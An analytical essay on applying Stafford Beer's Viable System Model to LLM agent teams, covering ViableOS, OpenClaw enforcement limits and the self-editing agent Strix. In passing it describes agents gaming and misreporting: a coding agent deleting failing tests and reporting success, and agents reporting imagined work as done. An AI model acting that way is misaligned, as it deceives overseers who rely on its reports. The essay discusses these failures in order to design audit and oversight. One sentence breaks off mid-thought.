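# The Viable System Model in recent designs for multi-agent AI and AI governance

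## The Viable System Model and who has applied it to AI

The Viable System Model (VSM) describes how organizations survive. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British operations researcher, published it in 1972 in his book *Brain of the Firm*. The model belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and institutions. Beer held that any organization that can survive in a changing environment performs five functions, which he numbered Systems 1 to 5. The organization does its primary work, keeps the units that do this work from disrupting one another, manages current operations as a whole, watches the outside world for change, and sets a purpose. Engineers, systems scientists and management writers have since applied the model to AI, some to design teams of software agents, others to plan organizations that run on such agents or to consider how society should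 govern them.

In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced the idea to a year he spent, starting in 1947, as an army psychologist in charge of 180 illiterate soldiers, where regularities in the behaviour of individual men seemed to carry over to the unit. He pursued the idea in the steel industry, where he mapped a model of the brain on to a company that made steel rods. The largest application was in Chile between 1971 and 1973, when Salvador Allende's government had him design a system for managing the economy, with a telex network between factories. The coup of September 1973 ended the project. Beer used "viable" in its dictionary sense, capable of independent existence.

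Most of the recent proposals concern LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop by a program. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one of them, for example to run a command, edit a file or search the web. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Because a model can read only so much at once, the agent also keeps notes in files as its memory. *Agents and Cybernetics*, a web essay on the ancestry of these systems, likens the loop to a thermostat, which measures the gap between the actual and desired temperature and acts to close it. Running several agents at once raises questions of organization that are few when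 one works alone. Two agents may edit the same file from different copies, one may repeat work that another has finished, or one may use up a budget that all of them need. No agent can see what the others have read or done unless somebody builds a channel for sharing it.

### The five systems in one small company

Take a company with one human founder that sells an appointment-booking app to dentists. LLM agents do the rest of the work. One group writes the code, another keeps the servers running, and a third does the marketing.

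These three groups are **System 1 (operations)**. In a 2020 chapter, summarised in the course notes *TB871*, Patrick Hoverstadt, a consultant with long practice in the model, gives four grounds on which organizations split their primary activities: technology, geography, customers and time. The company has split by technology. If it had split by customer, with one group of agents serving the large dental chains and another the single practices, each group would have needed its own programmers, and the two would have clashed over different things from the current groups.

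Suppose the server agents cut the app's memory limit to save money. The coding agents see tests fail and raise the limit. The next morning, the server agents see the bill and lower the limit again. Each group is doing its job properly, but the limit swings back and forth until somebody notices. **System 2 (coordination)** exists to damp such swings, so the charts in Beer's *Diagnosing the System* (1985) label it "anti-oscillatory". In this company, it could consist of a release calendar, a list of who may change which setting, and a rule that an agent locks a file before editing it. Hoverstadt says an organization needs more coordination mechanisms when it has more activities, when those activities depend more on one another, and when they affect the same environment more. He lists the absence of these mechanisms among the three most common faults found in diagnoses of organizations.

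**System 3 (control)** allocates resources and is responsible for current operations as a whole. Here, a manager agent divides the monthly budget for model calls and server rental, sets targets, and moves money from marketing to coding when a release slips. *Agents and Cybernetics* compares System 2, by contrast, to breathing, which needs no attention. It recommends that scheduling and the removal of duplicate work run automatically, so that they take up no room in the text that the System 3 model has to read.

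The manager knows the groups mainly through their reports, and a coding agent can report that every test passes after deleting the ones that failed. **System 3\* (audit)**, pronounced "three star", checks the work directly. Somebody occasionally reruns the full test suite from a clean copy or reads the raw server logs. Hoverstadt calls this sort of practice monitoring. It is sporadic, so that staff do not feel constantly watched, and unannounced, so that nobody can make things look better beforehand. It also skips a level of management and goes into depth. He recommends it to counter what he calls the control dilemma, in which managers who fear losing control demand ever more reports and so breed distrust. The last three features apply well enough to software, but the concern about staff feelings matters little there, since the main objection to continuous inspection is probably its cost.

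**System 4 (intelligence)** anticipates changes outside the company and works out how the company should respond. For example, a competitor might halve its price, the supplier might withdraw the model on which the agents run, or a legislature might change the rules on patient data. Some of this work resembles marketing, but the marketing agents in System 1 sell the present app, while System 4 considers whether dentists will still want it in two years. Hoverstadt also gives System 4 the job of maintaining the organization's model of itself. He takes the logic of the whole VSM from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

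Whoever looks after present operations will want the agents to clear the backlog of bugs, while whoever looks ahead may want them to rebuild the app for veterinary surgeons. **System 5 (policy)**, here the founder, settles such conflicts by deciding what the company is for. It can be hard to decide who belongs in System 5. Beer liked to tell how he had assumed that in Chile it was President Allende, and how Allende corrected him, saying it was the people. Beer also described how System 5 characteristically fails. People usually reach it by promotion from System 3, and when something breaks they return to the work they understand and stay there. A founder who used to be a programmer and spends the month repairing the coding agents' mistakes has left the company without a System 5. If nobody is watching the market either, the company can only react, and Beer compared an organization in this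 state to a cat without its higher brain.

Ordinary reports go from the groups to the manager and then to the founder, and each step condenses them. If a server agent discovers that anyone on the internet can read the patient records, that route is too slow. The **algedonic channel** (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) is an alarm route that carries such a signal past the intermediate levels to System 5. Beer also wanted routine alarms with a numerical trigger. He compared actuality, what a unit is doing now, with capability, what it could do now with its existing resources. If the coding group could close 60 bug reports a week and closes 40, the ratio is two thirds, and a statistically significant departure from the expected level triggers an alert. Good news can trigger one too. Accounts differ on the path an alarm takes. In some, the signal goes straight to System 5. In *Agents and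 Cybernetics*, it enters at Systems 3 and 5. In others, it climbs one level each time a deadline passes without a remedy. A designer has to pick one, because every level along the way can delay an alarm that climbs by deadlines.

The last part of the model is **recursion**, Beer's theorem that every viable system contains viable systems and is contained in one. The coding group in the example has its own operations (one agent writes features, another writes tests, a third reviews), its own queue for merging changes, its own division of the budget, somebody to watch for changes in the programming libraries it depends on, and a standing idea of what good code is. The company in turn sits inside an industry. Of the five systems, only System 1 contains smaller viable systems; a release calendar, for example, does not. Beer extended the chain down to cells and molecules and up to the planet, and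 he insisted that the observer chooses where to draw the boundaries, since any one system belongs to many chains.

### What Beer claimed, and on what evidence

Beer called the five subsystems necessary and sufficient for viability, though he admitted that another scheme of classification might have produced a different number. He also wrote, about employees whom a firm replaces when they leave, that an element's identity does not matter as long as its function is performed. Practitioners read the model in a similar way, as a list of functions that have to exist in some form but need not be departments. Hoverstadt points out that in a small organization one person may perform several of them. A multi-agent design therefore does not need a separate agent for each system. In the dental company, the founder is System 5 and does part of System 4. System 2 is a calendar and a locking rule that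 run without an AI model, and a scheduled script could handle most of System 3\*.

The evidence comes mostly from consulting by Beer and people who learned from him. The cases he listed include a bakery, an engineering firm, steel, insurance, railways, health services and national governments. He stressed that clients had paid for the work, but he did not claim "success" if that meant massive change, and he noted that nobody had kept a systematic archive of the cases. Because no one can prove a model, he offered falsifiability as the test, and he reported that the regularities had held as more systems were mapped.

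I find it hard to say what would falsify the claim, and

People often asked Beer whether any organization that exists is viable by definition. He replied that its days may be numbered, or that it may be barely viable. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to disprove. If an organization with no visible System 4 survives for decades, a defender of the model can always say that the function exists unnoticed or that the organization will eventually fail. The model seems safer as a checklist for diagnosis than as a law about survival.

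### Variety and Ashby's law

Beer wanted all this structure because the world outside an organization can do more things than its managers can. He measured the imbalance by **variety**, the number of distinguishable states a system can have, which for a light switch is two. The measure comes from Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, who used it to derive a limit on what any regulator can achieve.

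Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, began with a game for two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a rewrite of the chapter on the website of Tim Kellogg's agent Strix, gives the first table like this:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
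| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R wants the letter a, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could force b or c just as easily. Now give D more rows than R has columns, and keep one feature of the table, that no letter occurs twice in the same column. Each column can then produce a given letter for only one row, so all R's columns together can produce it for at most as many rows as there are columns. Writing D and R for the number of moves each player has, it follows that

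number of distinct outcomes ≥ D / R.

This is the counting form of the **law of requisite variety**, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows.

Suppose the dental company's server agents face 12 kinds of fault and have 4 responses: restart the app, undo the last release, add a machine, or block an address. Suppose also that no response produces the same outcome for two kinds of fault. Each outcome, including normal service, can then follow at most 4 of the faults, so there must be at least 12/4 = 3 outcomes, perhaps normal service, slow service and an outage. With 6 responses the minimum falls to 2, and the agents can hold the outcome constant only if they have 12. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. The 12 faults are about 3.58 bits of variety, the 4 responses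 remove 2 bits, and the remaining 1.58 bits correspond to 3 outcomes.

These figures are minimums, and a badly arranged table can leave more outcomes. The agents also have to tell the faults apart. If they restart the app whatever happens, the 12 faults still lead to 12 different outcomes, and the other three responses make no difference. In Ashby's terms, R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. The count also doesn't settle which outcomes are acceptable, and three outcomes are fine if the dentists never notice them.

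The bound depends on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column, which Ashby later relaxed. If each response can produce the same outcome for *k* different disturbances, the minimum drops to D/(*k*R). If a restart cures three of the twelve faults, and each of the other responses cures three more, the bound is 12/(3 × 4) = 1, so four responses may be enough. Real repairs often fix several faults, so the number of things that can go wrong does not by itself determine how many responses an agent needs.

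Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law of requisite variety is a limited tautology, and that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook options for effective control. The first point is less contested than it seems. Ashby wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment because it is a statement about possible arrangements in a table, and Beer retorted that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. The second point is the one that matters for design. The theorem is secure, but when applied to a company or an agent it gives only a direction, not a number, until somebody lists the disturbances, responses and outcomes and checks how often outcomes repeat.

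Beer drew from it the practical rule that a regulator with too little variety should either reduce the variety that reaches it (**attenuation**) or increase its own (**amplification**). A dashboard that sorts four hundred server messages into five groups attenuates for the founder. A written refund policy that every agent applies amplifies the founder's one decision into hundreds. Beer warned that amplification works only on something with content that can be expanded, such as a map reference, and not on an order to cut all costs by 10 per cent. He also warned against adding variety in the wrong place. He observed that psychiatry had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, and that the names did not widen the choice of treatment. Similarly, a superb dashboard does not give a founder more ways to act if its only controls are "pause" and "resume".

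### From self-managing software to LLM agents

Computer scientists applied the model to software well before LLMs. Thompson's doctoral thesis at Liverpool John Moores University, *Viable Computing Systems* (2011), starts from autonomic computing, IBM's idea that software too complex for people to maintain should regulate itself, as the autonomic nervous system regulates the body. Thompson wanted software that stays operational in a hostile and changing environment, so she took its structure from Beer's VSM, which she rewrote in set theory. A subscript on each symbol marks which of the systems it denotes, and a superscript marks the level of recursion, so a designer can write down the relations between systems at one level and between levels. Two case studies apply the notation to an adaptive software system, first in a closed environment and then in an open one. Thompson presents them as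 proof of concept but leaves translating the framework into code as future potential, so the thesis does not show that a program designed this way would stay operational.

LLM agents make the Viable System Model easier to try in AI design, because a designer can describe a role in ordinary language and give it to an LLM. *Agents and Cybernetics* gives the simplest mapping: worker agents are System 1, the message-passing layer is System 2, an orchestrating agent is System 3, a planning agent is System 4, and the standing instructions that encode values and limits are System 5. Among other applications of the model, ViableOS specifies a team of agents, Strix and the Viable System Generator are single agents with a lasting memory and identity, and the CASE framework deals with human supervision of agents. Perez Rios (2025), in *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*,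 uses the model to diagnose what AI may do to institutions and society.

| Proposal | What is being designed | Form and date |
|---|---|---|
| Perez Rios | Governance, from the individual to the planet | Journal article, August 2025 |
| *Agents and Cybernetics* | Agent team | Web essay, November 2025 or later |
| ViableOS | Agent team | Specification |
| Strix (Tim Kellogg) | Single agent | Software agent |
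| Viable System Generator | Single agent | Software agent |
| CASE framework | Organization: human supervision of agents | Framework |

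## Specifying a team of agents: roles, channels and budgets

ViableOS is a free program that turns a description of an organization into instructions and settings for a team of LLM agents. Philipp Enderle wrote it in early 2026, after trying to run part of his own business with agents. An engineer, he spent nine years as a consultant designing organizational structures for large German car companies, and now runs a small firm that sells software to therapists.

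Enderle's *Your AI Agents Need an Org Chart* describes three agents that each worked well alone. One fixed bugs and built features, one watched the server, and one wrote marketing copy and researched competitors. Within a week of running together, the marketing agent had published a comparison table advertising two features the firm had not built, and the coding agent had rewritten part of the login system. Nobody told the server agent about the rewrite, so it flagged the new version as a breaking change and sent Enderle an alert at two in the morning. As a consultant, he had seen marketing departments promise what engineering could not deliver. He scored his team against Beer's functions, counting audit separately as a sixth, and found that it had only operations.

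Enderle's redesign blocks the false advertising by requiring the marketing agent to check with product development before it mentions a feature and to get his approval before it publishes anything. The approval would probably have been enough by itself, provided he read the table carefully, and someone could take that precaution without knowing Beer's work. The night alert is better evidence for the value of System 2. Enderle could have approved that deployment himself and still received the alert, because his approval would not have informed the agent monitoring the server. He now has a rule that every deployment of a new feature notifies that agent.

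### From an interview to a folder of files

Enderle keeps the code in a public repository, *ViableOS*, under the username philipp-lm. A user starts with either an interview, with a language model acting as a VSM consultant, or a six-step web form. In the form, the user picks a template, describes the organization's identity, lists its teams, sets the budget and chooses models, specifies which decisions are reserved for a human, and finishes with a review. Eleven templates cover businesses such as a law firm, an online shop and a restaurant, and a twelfth is blank.

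Either route produces one configuration file. In the sample that Enderle published for his own firm, the file opens with a purpose and three values, such as "Reliability over speed", and then has an entry for each system. The entry for System 4 lists competitors, technologies and regulations to watch. The program fills in much of the rest from the interview. An organization of one or two people gets short deadlines, frequent human approval and daily reports, while one of ten or more gets longer deadlines, more autonomy for the agents and weekly reports. If the user mentions regulators, the program adds a monthly review of the assumptions behind the strategy. The user can override all of these defaults. Enderle says they draw on fifty years of organizational theory, but he does not derive the figures from it.

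A checker then looks for missing parts, and a generator writes the files for OpenClaw, a program that runs LLM agents and gives them tools, memory and a schedule. ViableOS can also export a configuration to LangGraph, a framework in which developers define an agent workflow as a graph.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The agent's identity, values and behavioural rules |
| SKILL.md | Limits, procedures, and rules against going round in circles |
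| HEARTBEAT.md | Scheduled tasks and how often to do them |
| AGENTS.md | The other agents in the team |
| USER.md | The human operator |
| MEMORY.md | A template for the agent's notes |
| coordination_rules.md | Rules shared by the whole team |
| org_memory.md | Notes shared by the whole team |
| openclaw.json | Models, substitute models and permissions |

Each agent has a separate workspace with its own copy of the first six files. The package contains one agent per operating unit, plus a coordinator, an optimizer, an auditor (which runs on another provider's model), a scout for System 4 and a guardian for System 5. A firm with three operating units therefore runs eight agents, five of which do none of its primary work. The dental company in the previous section needed no agent for System 2 or System 5.

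Those five management agents add to the cost of model calls, which Enderle lists as the complaint he hears most from people who run agent teams. ViableOS divides a monthly dollar budget among the agents and assigns each one a model from a list of 23 by seven providers. The user can change the weight of any agent. Enderle's first sample configuration gave 60 per cent of resources to product development and 20 per cent each to the server and marketing units, which left nothing for the other agents. If the five management agents each took 5 per cent, they would use a quarter of the budget. Enderle has published no figures on how much duplicate work, rework and human attention they save, so it is unclear whether they are worth the expense.

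His description of the calculator also concerns allocation and does not mention a spending cap. An agent that repeats a failed request all night could exceed its share unless the model provider, or another program that handles the payments, cuts it off.

### Authority and channels

The **autonomy matrix** lists, for each operating unit, what its agent may do alone, what it may do after coordinating with others, and what needs approval. In Enderle's firm, the coding agent may fix bugs alone but needs approval for new features. The server agent may monitor and send alerts alone but needs approval for deployments. The marketing agent may draft alone, has to consult product development before naming a feature, and needs approval to publish.

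One entry can limit the effect of another. The same configuration reserves publishing to production for the human, so the coding agent may fix a bug on its own authority but may not release the fix to customers. A firm that handles patient data may well want that restriction, but it means bug fixes reach customers only as fast as the founder can review them.

Three **operating modes** (normal, elevated and crisis) determine how much the agents may do alone, how often they report and how soon they escalate a problem. In the dental company, a suspected leak of patient records might put every unit in crisis mode, so that the coding agents would need approval to merge even small fixes and would report every hour. Every agent has to work from the current mode, so the mode could be stored in one place and checked by a program before every action. If it is recorded only in each agent's notes, one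 agent can carry on as normal after the others have switched.

The most distinctive rule is that operating units send messages only to System 2. Enderle, in *Your Multi-Agent Framework Handles Operations. What About the Other Five?*, argues for structured channels by counting links. If each of *n* agents can write to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels, or 20 for five agents. He adds that in such a team a dispute over resources looks the same as a strategic worry or an emergency.

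If units communicate through a coordinator, each needs one channel to it and one back, so *n* units need 2*n* channels. Five units then need 10 channels instead of 20, and ten need 20 instead of 90. Three units need six either way, so a coordinator doesn't reduce the number of channels in Enderle's own firm. Each message between units must also be sent twice, and the coordinator has to read all of them. The argument from sorting holds at any size, because a coordinator can label a message as a clash over a deadline or a contradiction between two outputs before passing it on.

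Enderle's accounts of the rule are not entirely consistent. His March diagram links the operating units directly to one another, as Beer's charts do. In his February post, he compares System 2 to traffic lights and warns against thinking of it as a coordinator agent, yet the generated package contains one. Taken literally, the rule would also stop an operating unit from raising an alarm with System 5, which another ViableOS specification allows any agent to do. The permissions presumably include an exception for alarms. Without one, an emergency would have to wait for the coordinator.

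The coordinator's main job is to detect conflicts: two units that need the same resource, deadlines that cannot both be met, and outputs that contradict each other. It also has a set of "transduction" mappings, Beer's term for translating a message when it crosses from one part of an organization to another. For example, a programmer's note that a change alters the database schema has to become a warning to the marketing unit that the demonstration site will be down on Tuesday.

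Each of these rules is easy to write, but signalstack, a developer who also runs several agents, commented on Enderle's February post that the hard part was thinking of all the situations that should trigger one. With too many rules, the agents waited for permission to do trivial things, and with too few they got in each other's way. Enderle replied that a team with this problem should redraw its operating units before it adds rules. Agents that each build a separate feature need little more than common standards and tools, he wrote, but if development, sales and marketing need one another for every task, almost any action has side effects elsewhere. Signalstack agreed that much of the trouble came from two agents working on the same data store. Enderle's own design divides his firm into development, servers and marketing, the kind of division that by his account needs the most coordination.

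### Directives, deadlines and alarms

System 3 can tell an operating unit to change how it works, for instance by using a cheaper model for routine tasks. The instruction enters the agent's context window, where Enderle estimates it stays for perhaps 20 to 40 turns before newer messages push it out. Without the instruction, the agent goes back to the more expensive model.

Enderle's remedy is **directive tracking**, which he calls *Vollzug*, German for the execution of an order. The agent has 30 minutes to acknowledge a directive and 48 hours to carry it out, and must then report what changed, with evidence. A missed deadline automatically escalates the matter. Enderle attributes the term to Beer and may have learned it through Martin Pfiffner, whom he names as his authority on the model.

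Acknowledgement catches directives that never arrived, and the execution deadline catches those the agent has forgotten. Neither helps when an agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. Enderle notes that a report of a completed task reads the same whether the agent did the work or imagined it. Requiring evidence helps only if somebody checks it against the files, since the agent that wrote the report also chose the evidence.

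The execution deadline grows with the organization, from 12 hours for two people to a week for ten. That is sensible for people with other work to do, but an agent can often switch models in seconds, and the size of the firm has little effect on how long that takes. An agent that acknowledges the order and then forgets it can keep spending at the old rate for two days before the deadline expires. A deadline based on the type of task would suit agents better.

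When a deadline passes, the matter follows one of four **escalation chains**. The last column below shows the longest the human might wait to hear about the matter if every agent in the chain stays silent until its deadline.

| Kind of problem | Path | Time allowed per step | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | System 2, System 3, human | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Quality | System 3, human | 2 hours | 2 hours |
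| Strategic | System 4, System 5, human | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Algedonic | System 5, human | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

A forgotten operational directive could thus take 52 hours (48 plus 4) to reach the human. The algedonic chain is a compromise between the two alarm designs described earlier, one that goes straight to the top and one that moves up a level when a deadline passes. It skips the middle levels but gives the guardian agent up to 15 minutes before the alarm goes to the human. In Enderle's firm, where one person makes all the important decisions, I see no strong reason why an alarm about patient records shouldn't reach that person and the guardian at the same time.

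Deadlines also need a timer, because an LLM agent does nothing between turns and cannot notice that two hours have passed unless something wakes it. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to the program, OpenClaw wakes an agent whenever it has a message to answer and otherwise about every 30 minutes. An agent should therefore acknowledge a directive in time if it arrives as a message. But a missing message doesn't wake an agent, so if the agents themselves watched the deadlines at that default interval, they could overlook an expired 15-minute alarm for nearly half an hour. ViableOS can schedule more frequent wake-ups, but this takes more model calls, and an ordinary timer program would do the job for almost nothing.

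System 4, the scout, keeps a register of the premises on which the strategy rests, looks for early signs of change and sends briefings to System 3. System 5, the guardian, watches the balance between Systems 3 and 4. Enderle calls the two ways of losing that balance "navel-gazing" and "strategy tourism". He also specifies a "basta constraint" for System 5, which presumably concerns the right to end an argument.

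### The triple index

Directives specify what a unit should change, but System 3 also has to identify which units need changing. ViableOS has it track actuality and capability, the two measures behind Beer's routine alarms, and **potentiality**, what a unit could do if the organization developed its resources and removed the obstacles. philipp-lm lists all three, along with a "deviation logic" for detecting when they drift, but gives no formulas on the project's front page, though Beer's are simple.

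Suppose that in the dental company a support unit answers 60 questions a day. With its present model and budget it could answer 80 if it did not keep waiting for other units. With a better search tool it could answer 100. Then

productivity = actuality / capability = 60/80 = 0.75

latency = capability / potentiality = 80/100 = 0.8

performance = actuality / potentiality = 60/100 = 0.6.

Performance is productivity times latency, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A manager who saw only this figure would treat the unit the same as another that also answers 60 questions a day and could reach 100 with a better tool, but is already working at its limit. The second unit's capability is 60, so its productivity is 1 and its latency is 0.6. Pressing it to work harder would achieve nothing, whereas the first unit could answer 20 more questions a day without any investment.

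The split between productivity and latency depends on an honest estimate of capability. If the first unit's agent reports a capability of 60, its productivity rises from 0.75 to 1 and its latency falls to 0.6. Performance doesn't change, because it is the product of the two and capability cancels out. System 3 should therefore make its own measurement of capability, perhaps by giving the unit a day's work with all the obstacles removed.

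LLM agents raise a further difficulty that Beer's factories seldom had, because a provider can replace a model overnight and an operator with a larger budget can buy a better one in a minute. Capability and potentiality can then shift from week to week, and the ratios may change for reasons unrelated to how the unit works. Counting answers also doesn't show whether they are right.

### Two agents and one web page

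Suppose the dental company runs on a ViableOS package, and two of its agents have changes to make to the page that describes the app. The marketing agent's change would add a sentence saying that the app sends reminders by text message, and the coding agent's would replace the booking form.

Each agent works in its own workspace, which prevents the agents from overwriting each other's drafts but also hides the conflict until one of them tries to publish. The marketing agent has to confirm that the reminders exist. It is not allowed to ask the coding agent directly, so it writes to the coordinator, which forwards the question and later returns the answer. This takes four messages instead of the two needed for a direct exchange.

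The coordinator now has information about the marketing agent's work on the page. If it also has information about the booking form, it can detect that both changes affect the same page and put them in order. The form goes in first, and the marketing agent then adds its sentence to the new version. If no rule covers the case, System 3 receives it, either from the coordinator or when the two hours run out. System 3 decides and sends the marketing agent a directive to start again from the new page, with 30 minutes to acknowledge and 48 hours to comply. If System 3 also fails to respond, the founder hears about it after four hours. Either way, the founder still has to approve publication.

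All of this depends on the coordinator being told about the change to the form. The coding agent may consider the change a bug fix that it can make alone, and not report it. The founder then approves the new form on Monday and the reminder sentence on Tuesday. The marketing agent's copy of the page predates Monday, so publishing it restores the old form, even though every agent stayed within its authority and nobody reported a conflict.

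Programmers solved much of this problem decades ago with version control, software that records every change to a file. When two people independently edit the same lines, the program doesn't combine the versions until somebody chooses between them. It merges edits that are further apart, keeping both. Neither person has to report what they are doing, and the software would have caught this conflict without any model calls. A coordinator agent is more useful when the contradiction is in the meaning. For example, version control can't detect the contradiction if a page promises text-message reminders but the price list has them as a paid extra.

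### Text and enforcement

OpenClaw determines how much of the design constrains the agents. Its *Agent workspace* describes AGENTS.md as operating instructions and SOUL.md as persona, tone and boundaries, and the program loads both at the start of every session. Loading a file adds its text to the model's input but does not stop the model from acting against it. The limit is explicit for another file, TOOLS.md, which offers guidance on tools but does not control which tools are available.

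The autonomy matrix, the operating modes, the directive procedure and the coordination rules are all text of this kind, and an agent may not read all of it. Bau Lab reports that an agent reads SOUL.md on its first action because of an instruction in AGENTS.md, so ViableOS's behavioural rules, which are in SOUL.md, would depend on a line in another file. The shared coordination rules are stored outside every agent's workspace, so an agent will see them only if its own files repeat them or direct it to them.

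The settings in openclaw.json are firmer. OpenClaw lets the owner list the tools each agent may and may not use, and it can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. An agent without the tools for writing files or running commands cannot change the web page. The rule that the marketing agent may draft but not publish is only a request unless somebody withholds the password for the live site from that agent.

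Rules about which agents may message each other are only partly enforced. Cross-agent messaging is on by default, and OpenClaw's *Configuration* has a setting that lists the agents allowed to take part. Its example is a list of names, with no pairs of sender and receiver. If the setting can express only this, it can exclude an agent from messaging, but it cannot let the marketing agent write to the coordinator while forbidding it to write to the coding agent. ViableOS's central rule about channels would then depend on the agents following it, or on another program that inspects each message.

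ViableOS tells agents about deadlines, such as one of 30 minutes, but does not enforce them. Enderle says the program generates the configuration of an organization but does not yet run the organization. In March 2026, ViableOS had no live timers for directives, no automatic routing of escalations and no control room for watching the agents.

### Checks, tests and present state

The checker applies six completeness tests, matching the number of functions Enderle counts, and warns about problems that practitioners have reported. It would have caught the fault in Enderle's original team, which had entries only for operations. Such a check can confirm that a configuration has a System 4 entry, but not that the entry lists the right competitors or that the scout's briefings ever change a decision.

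The repository also has 245 automated tests, which cover the format of the configuration file, the step that turns interview answers into specifications, the generator and the checker. Passing them is good evidence that the program writes the files its author intended. None of these parts runs a team of agents, so the tests cannot show whether an agent that reads the files will acknowledge an order, or whether eight agents organized this way do better than three that coordinate through a shared calendar. Enderle agrees that his specifications started from theory and need to be validated in practice.

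Enderle makes a stronger claim for the design when he rates it against other frameworks. In his table, a tick means a function is present, a cross means it is absent, and a warning sign, given here as "partly", seems to mean something in between.

| | Operations | Coordination | Control | Audit | Intelligence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
| LangGraph | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
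| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| AutoGen | partly | partly | no | no | no | no |
| ViableOS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The ratings are his own, and he publishes no criteria for them. They broadly match the experience of Signalstack, a developer who builds on parts of LangGraph and reported that most frameworks supply operations, while everything above that had to be written by hand.

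The cross for LangGraph under coordination is too harsh, though. LangGraph lets a developer specify how to combine two updates that parallel steps make to the same piece of shared data. This is a small part of System 2, and the software applies the rule regardless of what the models do. ViableOS can also export its whole design to LangGraph, which suggests that LangGraph can support coordination. The crosses make more sense if they mean that these frameworks leave the other functions to the developer. The ticks for ViableOS mean that it writes specifications for all six functions. In March 2026, its software performed few of them while agents were running.

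Under the roadmap, version 0.3 would add a runtime engine, and version 0.4 would add support for further frameworks and benchmarks. Enderle also planned to try the system on his own firm and publish the results. On 8 April 2026, the software index pt-edge listed the repository as last changed on 2 March, with five stars (bookmarks from other users) and one copy made by another developer. In late June, the newest post in the feed of Enderle (2026) was still the one from 2 March, so he had not published any results of the trial in that feed.

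## Agents that keep their own memory and identity

ViableOS gives Beer's five functions to separate agents. Tim Kellogg, a programmer who writes about AI, and Norman Hilbert, an organizational consultant in Bonn, each look for all five in a single LLM agent that runs for weeks and keeps its own notes. In both their projects, System 5 is mainly a text about the agent's identity and values, which the agent works from and may rewrite.

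Kellogg built his agent, Strix, to keep track of tasks and reminders because he has ADHD. *Strix the Stateful Agent* (Kellogg, 2025) describes how he spent a couple of weekends connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models as agents, to the chat service Discord. He learned of the Viable System Model only afterwards, according to his January 2026 post *Viable Systems*. His mapping of Strix onto the model therefore describes an agent that already worked, and Strix doesn't test whether starting from Beer's model leads to a better agent.

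Much of the public material on Strix comes from the agent itself. Kellogg's sites carry essays that the agent generated, signed Strix, and some of his GitHub notes are in its voice. Strix's statements about itself, including any figures, are self-reports.

### Five functions in one agent

Kellogg names a general equivalent for each system. *VSM* (tkellogg, 2026), a set of notes under his GitHub username, adds detail on what performs each system's role in Strix.

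| System | Equivalent in an AI agent | In Strix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (operations) | Tool calls, inference | Sending messages, editing files, searching the web |
| 2 (coordination) | Concurrency control, step-by-step reasoning | Git; a lock that lets only one run work at a time |
| 3 (control) | Planning, to-do lists, budgets | A list of at most three priorities; project files |
| 4 (intelligence) | Reading the inbox, the news, databases | Scheduled scans; monitoring of the social network Bluesky |
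| 5 (policy) | Identity, purpose, values | Stored texts on persona, values and manner of speaking |

System 2 fits a single agent least well because its job is to keep operating units from disrupting one another. The lock does this between runs by holding new messages in a queue while the agent is busy, so two runs can't change the same memory at once. Reasoning inside one answer has no second unit to coordinate with, and the GitHub notes leave it out. The mapping also lacks the smaller viable systems that Beer's recursion requires inside System 1, since a tool call isn't a viable system.

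The firmest System 3 control is one the agent cannot edit. Kellogg first paid for each model call, then switched to a subscription that caps use in each five-hour period and each week. He has to log in again every week to keep Strix running.

### One run, from waking to storage

A run starts when a Discord message or reaction arrives, when a job the agent scheduled falls due, or every two hours on a timer. Kellogg calls the two-hourly runs "perch time", after the way owls hunt.

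The model keeps nothing between runs, so the program then builds the prompt from scratch. It loads the **memory blocks**, short named texts that the model always sees. *Memory Architecture for a Synthetic Being* (Strix, 2025) divides them into core blocks, such as `persona` and `bot_values`, and index blocks, which record what the agent knows and where to find it. A block is core if the agent would be recognizably different without it. The program also adds the last 40 entries of a journal and a list of the past week's successes. All this must fit in about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so research notes and project histories stay in files that the model opens when it needs them.

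In a two-hour run, the model checks a backlog and either picks one thing to do or stays silent. The model sends messages through tool calls, so a run can produce several messages or none.

The model may rewrite any memory block at any time, including the blocks that state its values. It may also edit anything in its folder of working files, as long as it records the change in Git and uploads it for Kellogg to see. To change its own program code, it has to work on a separate copy, run the tests and submit a proposal, which Kellogg deploys by hand from his laptop. Changes to the code therefore need human approval but changes to the agent's identity don't, even though Kellogg calls System 5, which covers identity, the most important part of the agent.

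Before the run ends, the agent writes a journal entry with the time, the topics, what Kellogg said he would do and what the agent intends. Changing a block creates a new version, and the old one stays in storage. Everything else in the model's context is lost when the run ends. Kellogg has kept the blocks in Letta, a memory service for agents, then in a database table that only gains rows, and later in text files under Git.

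### Why identity text might prevent collapse

A language model left running with no new input tends to repeat itself, which Kellogg calls **collapse**. He pictures the model as a muffin tin in which each cup is a stable pattern of behaviour, or attractor basin. Training fixes the cups, and the identity text determines which one the agent falls into. As the agent edits its own memory, it sinks deeper into that cup. Without an identity text, the model falls into its default pattern, such as repeatedly offering further help.

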